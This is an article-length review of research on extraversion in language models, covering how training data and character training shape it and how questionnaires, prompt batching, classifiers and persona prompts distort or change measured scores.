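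*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a further reason to think that some characters in the training text matter more than others. The researchers fine-tuned models on stories with two types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones. In the stories, one type mentioned bees when told not to do something, and the other mentioned crows. Whether the assistant later mentioned bees or crows in the same situation showed which type had influenced it more. Characters who resembled the assistant had the strongest influence, but a prompt that made the assistant sarcastic shifted the influence towards sarcastic characters. Assistant-like characters also had more influence on a base model fine-tuned on the same stories and prompted to act like an assistant.

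If personality traits spread in the same way as these arbitrary habits, an assistant's extraversion would depend more on how outgoing the corpus's helpful, polite characters are, such as its receptionists, than on how many extraverts the corpus contains. Tuning doesn't erase what the model learned about other characters, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still change an instruction-tuned model's behaviour with a trait direction taken from the base model about halfway through pretraining.

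### How developers train character now

Developers increasingly choose an assistant's character on purpose. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trains for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, while OpenAI trains its models to follow a document called the Model Spec. Neither company has published its full method, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version.

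The researchers began with about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a humorous assistant that enjoys playful banter. A larger model wrote replies in that character, and preference tuning taught a smaller assistant to favour them over its own replies. The smaller assistant then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on these as well. They did this for 11 characters and three models.

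To measure the result, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model judge from the reply which trait it had chosen. Thousands of these choices produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same character. The preference pairs and the 12,000 reflections and conversations had largely overridden the differences left by the models' original training.

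Preference tuning produced many of these changes in extraversion, so its negligible effect in the Tulu 2 models doesn't show that the method is weak. The preference pairs used to train those models didn't differ in extraversion. *Personality Vector* (2025) favors training on example replies, citing an earlier finding that this conveys personality better than preference tuning, but Li and colleagues moved Llama-3-70B to both ends of the extraversion scale with each method.

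Although none of the 11 characters was a plain extravert or introvert, the same procedure would work for both. A developer could probably make an assistant more outgoing without changing the pretraining corpus, but it is less clear whether developers want to. The October 2026 revision described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care is closest to agreeableness, and none of the five requires an assistant to be talkative or seek company.

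Users may nevertheless reward extraversion. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that introverted and extraverted participants found an extraverted model equally competent, trustworthy and satisfying. The paper cites earlier studies in which models tended to be extraverted, and suggests that people may now see extraversion as the default. If raters also favor extraversion, preference tuning could raise it in some assistants while instruction tuning lowers it in others, depending on each developer's data.

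## How tests, prompts and classifiers shift the score

A model's extraversion score also depends on how researchers measure it. GPT-4 scored at the midpoint of the scale when given one question at a time and well above it when given twenty. Classifiers also make errors, and one trained on Reddit comments rated a character designed to be extraverted as an introvert. Such effects can hide a real shortfall in extraversion or create a false one. With suitable prompts, models answer and write like strong extraverts, so a shortage of sociable training text could affect only their default behaviour or the finer details of how they portray people.

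### One question or twenty at a time

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. They varied the number of questions per prompt and started a new conversation for each batch, so the model couldn't see its answers to earlier batches. With one question per prompt, GPT-4 averaged 3.00 on extraversion. With 20, it averaged 3.74, a rise of 0.89 human standard deviations (SDs). Its agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness rose by 1.20 to 1.42 SDs, and its neuroticism fell by 1.11. All five scores moved in the direction people generally consider desirable, and extraversion moved least.

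The other models changed by very different amounts. The table shows the average change across the five traits when the batch grew from 1 question to 10.

| Model | Change in points | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
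| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Scores generally changed more in larger and newer models, though they changed less in Claude 3 Haiku than in the older text-davinci-002. If extraversion changed less than the other traits in every model, as it did in GPT-4, these averages across traits overstate how much it rose.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to social desirability bias. In their account, a model infers from the questions that it is taking a personality test and then gives more flattering answers. When they showed models five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 per cent. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as asking it five questions at once.

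Shuffling the questions, changing the temperature and paraphrasing the items made little difference. The paraphrasing result makes it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 was simply agreeing with more statements as the batch grew. The average change across traits was 1.22 SDs on the standard test, 1.15 with no reversed items and 0.54 with every item reversed, so wording matters a good deal. But agreeing with reversed statements such as "Don't talk a lot" lowers extraversion, so a habit of agreeing can't explain why scores on the fully reversed test still moved in the desirable direction.

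In the interview with Stanford HAI, Salecha's co-author Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that models have seen this behaviour in their training data and that training on human feedback then reinforced it. If he is right, some of the training text raises extraversion scores because it shows people presenting themselves as outgoing. Salecha compared the change to an average person reaching the 90th percentile for extraversion. That slightly exaggerates GPT-4's result, since someone 0.89 SDs above average is at about the 81st percentile.

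GPT-4's starting score of 3.00 may mean only that it chose the middle option when a single question gave it little information. If so, part of the rise came from GPT-4 choosing more definite answers, and the lower score was no more accurate than the higher one.

### How a test can hide or create a gap

People flatter themselves on questionnaires too, so human norms already include some of this bias. What matters for a comparison is the difference between the two biases:

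measured gap = underlying gap + (model's bias − people's bias).

Here the underlying gap is the one that a test would find if nobody had a reason to give flattering answers. Suppose that a model is 0.6 SDs less extraverted than people, and that the test raises its score by 0.9 SDs and theirs by 0.3. The measured gap is then zero, and the shortfall disappears. If the model were really average, the same test would put it 0.6 SDs above people. (These numbers are invented.)

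The number of questions per prompt could determine whether GPT-4 appears more or less extraverted than people. Compared with the human norm of 3.18 on the Big Five Inventory, GPT-4 would score about 0.2 SDs lower with one question per prompt and 0.6 SDs higher with 20. The comparison is rough because the norm comes from a different questionnaire. Researchers who put each item in a separate prompt, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, may tend to get lower scores than those who paste in a whole questionnaire.

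### Making flattery harder

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a questionnaire format that leaves less room for flattering answers. They had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented characters with known Big Five levels. The models rated 60 statements twice as each character, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress raised extraversion scores in all nine models, and it also shifted the other four traits in the desirable direction.

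The researchers then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs. Each pair combined statements about two different traits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as almost equally desirable, and the character indicated which one fitted better. In the scoring model, the preference for the right-hand statement over the left-hand one depends on

(*a*₂θ₂ − *a*₁θ₁) / √2,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the character's levels on the left-hand and right-hand traits, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how strongly the statements reflect those traits (negative for reversed statements). Because both statements are equally flattering, a wish to impress gives no reason to prefer either. Of the 45 combinations of model and trait, all 45 shifted significantly on the rating scale, but only 4 did in the paired format.

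The paired format recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less accurately, partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues found that recent models' extraversion scores can still rise when a prompt gives a reason for higher scores. They did not measure default scores, so their results don't show whether models would score lower on extraversion than people on such a test.

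Another approach is to make the trait harder to recognise. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote 84 items from the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about values, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Models' answers to the rewritten items agreed better with their results on a separate scenario-type test. Salecha and colleagues' paraphrases may have failed to reduce the bias because they left the trait just as obvious. But the rewritten item about talkativeness is also less flattering than the original, so disguising the trait may not be the only reason for the better agreement.

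### Refusals, wording and the order of options

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* compares TRAIT, its scenario test, with three tests in which models describe themselves. The table shows averages for eight models, in per cent. The last three columns give the share of answers that changed when the researchers altered the instructions, the order of the options or the wording of the question.

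| Test | Refusals, open answers | Refusals, multiple choice | Changed with instructions | Changed with option order | Changed with wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (44 items) | 53.9 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 |
| IPIP-NEO (300 items) | 49.5 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 |
| Anthropic's yes-or-no test | 41.7 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| TRAIT | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

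Scenarios almost eliminated the refusals that can distort a score. For example, if a model refuses questions about parties more often than questions about being talkative, its extraversion score will depend mainly on talkativeness.

However, scenarios did not make answers less sensitive to wording. TRAIT was much less sensitive to option order than the two standard questionnaires, but the yes-or-no test was nearly as insensitive, even though it uses self-descriptions like the questionnaires. The number of possible answers may therefore matter more than the use of scenarios. TRAIT's four replies are grouped into two categories, high and low, whereas on a five-point scale a move from 4 to 5 counts as a changed answer but barely affects the score.

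Sensitivity to option order can make an unusual model look average. A model that favours the first option will agree with every item when "agree" comes first and disagree with every item when "disagree" does. On a balanced scale, both response patterns pull the score towards 3.

The number of answer options may also explain why temperature matters on some tests but not others. On the yes-or-no questions of the Spanish Eysenck test, GPT-4o's extraversion fell almost to zero at temperature 0. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found that temperature changed the spread of scores on the Big Five Inventory but hardly affected the averages. A model that leans slightly towards the quiet answer can choose the midpoint of a five-point scale, but it has to choose the introverted answer to a yes-or-no question.

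Scenario scores depend heavily on which scenarios are used. TRAIT has five for each description of extraverted behaviour, such as preferring sociable hobbies. A model with a stable preference would usually choose the sociable reply in all five scenarios or in none. The eight models did so for only 13.9 per cent of the descriptions, and they split three to two, in either direction, on 53.1 per cent. Choosing the sociable reply at random 37 per cent of the time, a typical rate for an assistant on this test, would produce similar figures of about 11 and 54 per cent. A model's choice in one scenario is therefore a poor predictor of its choice in another.

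### Self-description and behaviour

Han and colleagues tested whether models' questionnaire scores predict what they do. Twelve assistants completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk-taking task, a model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of most links between scores and behavior. For example, they expected models with higher extraversion scores to take more risks.

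Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, but chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant at the usual threshold, so the scores probably have some connection with behaviour. That connection doesn't follow the human pattern, because only 52 per cent of the significant associations ran in the same direction as in humans, and guessing would give 50 per cent. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model with a high extraversion score will act like an extravert.

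Some large models did better. Across all associations, including non-significant ones, 82 per cent matched the human direction for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance. None of the tasks measured sociability, so the study can't show whether a model that describes itself as outgoing would start more conversations.

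Tasks that match the questionnaires more closely haven't produced strong links either, so poor matching may not fully explain the weak ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that turns questionnaire statements directly into scenarios. Across 25 models and four traits, a model's self-rating often didn't predict its rank in the scenarios. The paper adds that a mismatch isn't always a mistake. When nearly everyone agrees on the right action, a model may choose it against its stated preference, much as a sociable person might stay home to meet a deadline.

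The problem might also lie in asking models about human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about the habits of chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. He compared the models' answers with ratings by 151 people of 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. Verbosity is the closest of these habits to extraversion, though a model can write long answers without being sociable. A model's claim to be talkative may therefore be more accurate than its other claims about itself.

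Given these results, a low or average questionnaire score is poor evidence of how sociably a model behaves. Ratings by another model are not a reliable check either. For responsiveness, another of Contreras's scales, models' self-descriptions agreed better with ratings by other models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18).

### Bias in classifiers and judges

A classifier trained on skewed text can also lower a model's score, even if the model itself learned from balanced text. Jayakumar and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier trained on PANDORA, the dataset of Reddit comments, rated even their extraverted poetry expert as highly introverted. Yet that character wrote longer answers on average and used emojis in every conversation, and human experts could recognise the intended personality in most conversations.

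An imbalance can mislead a classifier even if it has learned accurately how both groups write. The odds that it assigns to an author being extraverted are roughly

(extraverts / introverts in the training data) × *R*,

where *R* is how much more typical the text is of extraverts than of introverts. With the 1,920 extraverts and 7,134 introverts that the researchers cite, the first term is 0.27. If a reply is twice as typical of extraverts, the odds are 0.54, which is a probability of only 35 per cent. The reply would have to be nearly four times as typical of extraverts before the classifier favoured that label. If a reply contains no clues at all, the classifier falls back on the average of its training data and rates it as introverted. Jayakumar and colleagues' human experts found no sign of personality in some replies that the classifier had rated as introverted.

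The imbalance may not explain the whole result. The counts of extraverts and introverts are close to those for Reddit users with Myers-Briggs types, but the classifier predicts Big Five scores. The classifier probably learned from the smaller group of users with Big Five results, who averaged the 37th percentile on extraversion. Training on that group could make a neutral text look slightly introverted, but not highly introverted.

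The scoring is another possible explanation. The classifier's scores for the five traits added up to 1, so an equal split would give each trait only 0.2, which looks very introverted on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score on one trait also left less for the others. The extraverted character scored highest on openness, which may be why its extraversion score was even lower than the introverted character's.

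The Gemini model used as a second judge also leaned towards "introvert". It most often cited detailed explanations in the answers, and it also mentioned analytical or written communication. Experts answering questions in writing show these features whatever their personality. A judge that treats these features as signs of introversion will rate almost any chatbot as introverted, regardless of how the chatbot learned to write.

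A different classifier tended to label utterances as extraverted instead. Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, also had GPT-4o mini play an extravert and an introvert. In ice-breaking conversations, their classifier labelled 97.5 per cent of the extravert's utterances as extraverted, but also half of the introvert's. In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, it labelled 68 per cent of each character's utterances as extraverted. People who watched videos of the characters could still tell them apart in both settings.

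Scoring a model's text and human text with the same classifier removes much of this problem, because a constant bias affects both equally. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich did this with Reddit comments and found no substantial gap in extraversion. The comparison works less well if the bias depends on the type of text. For example, a classifier that scores detailed explanations as introverted would still underrate a chatbot relative to people who write short, casual replies.

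### How extraverted a model can be on request

A default score doesn't show how extraverted a model can be when prompted. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, four assistants prompted to show a high or low level of a trait averaged 85.2, where 100 means always choosing replies at the requested level. GPT-4 averaged 95.2. High extraversion was not among the hardest levels to produce, which were high psychopathy, high neuroticism and low conscientiousness.

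Researchers can also change a model's personality without changing its weights. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, added a trait direction, also called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. This method relies on differences that the model already represents.

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) describe a method that needs more training. A small separate network turns five target scores, each from 0 to 100, into 64 vectors that the model processes like the opening words of a prompt. They trained this network on about 46,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT and PANDORA, along with questionnaire answers that fitted each target. They then trained a small add-on to make the dialogue more natural, again without changing the model's original weights.

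To test the methods, the researchers had pairs of characters with random target scores talk to each other. Human raters judged which speaker showed more of a trait and how natural the dialogue was. The researchers also gave the characters two questionnaires that FATE-5 had not been trained on, and measured how far the scores were from the targets. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Correct speaker chosen (per cent) | Naturalness (0 to 100) | Questionnaire error (points) |
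|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 73.3 | 74.4 | 20.7 |
| Steering vector | 78.5 | 20.2 | 28.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 10.5 |

Guessing would identify the correct speaker 50 per cent of the time, and even a perfect method would miss some cases because two random targets can be very close. These figures cover all five traits. Only two of the ten conversation topics, making friends and social events, were about extraversion, so the results for that trait alone could be better or worse.

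The steering vector made traits easy to recognise in conversation, but its questionnaire error was about the same as if the model always scored 50 (28.9 points). A model can therefore sound extraverted in conversation without scoring as extraverted on a questionnaire.

FATE-5's success is weaker evidence of what the original model had learned, because its network was trained on new examples. When Cho and colleagues left out the questionnaire training, judges identified the correct speaker only 51.3 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Persona prompts are better evidence because they add no training, and they worked fairly well. Given this result and the near-perfect extraversion scores that Li and colleagues got from such prompts, under-sampling can explain only models' default behaviour or a lack of detail in their portrayals.

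### What the portrayals may lack

Prompts may produce caricatures instead of realistic extraverts. In the ice-breaking conversations that Han, Kwon and colleagues studied, positive-emotion words made up 8.7 per cent of the extravert's words and 4.2 per cent of the introvert's, a difference of more than 0.5 SDs. Among people, the correlation between extraversion and these words is only about 0.069. People two SDs above average on extraversion and people two SDs below it would therefore differ by only

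4 × 0.069 ≈ 0.28 SDs.

The comparison is approximate because the two standard deviations come from different kinds of text, but GPT-4o mini probably exaggerated the difference. Training on more text by ordinary extraverts might teach a model to portray them less extremely.

Training text may also lack details of casual speech. The characters differed on 26 measures of word use across the two settings, and 24 of the differences matched research on people. In the two exceptions, the extravert used more fillers such as "um" during the dispute, and the introvert used more informal language in the ice-breaking conversations. Training on too few transcripts of everyday conversation might explain these mismatches, though two out of 26 could easily be chance.

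Realistic combinations of traits are even harder to simulate. Carpi and De Vincenzo argue that simulated answers must give plausible scores and also reproduce how much people vary and how their traits correlate. When the TRAIT researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to show particular traits, the correlations between traits resembled those in people but were stronger. Such a model might portray cheerful, confident extraverts well but do worse with an anxious extravert, or with someone who talks all day at work and hardly at all at home.

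These tests also can't detect whether a model is bad at idle conversation, because they always give it a subject, such as a poem, a dispute or a question about making friends. A model could get a perfect extraversion score and still be poor at keeping a conversation going when there is nothing particular to discuss.
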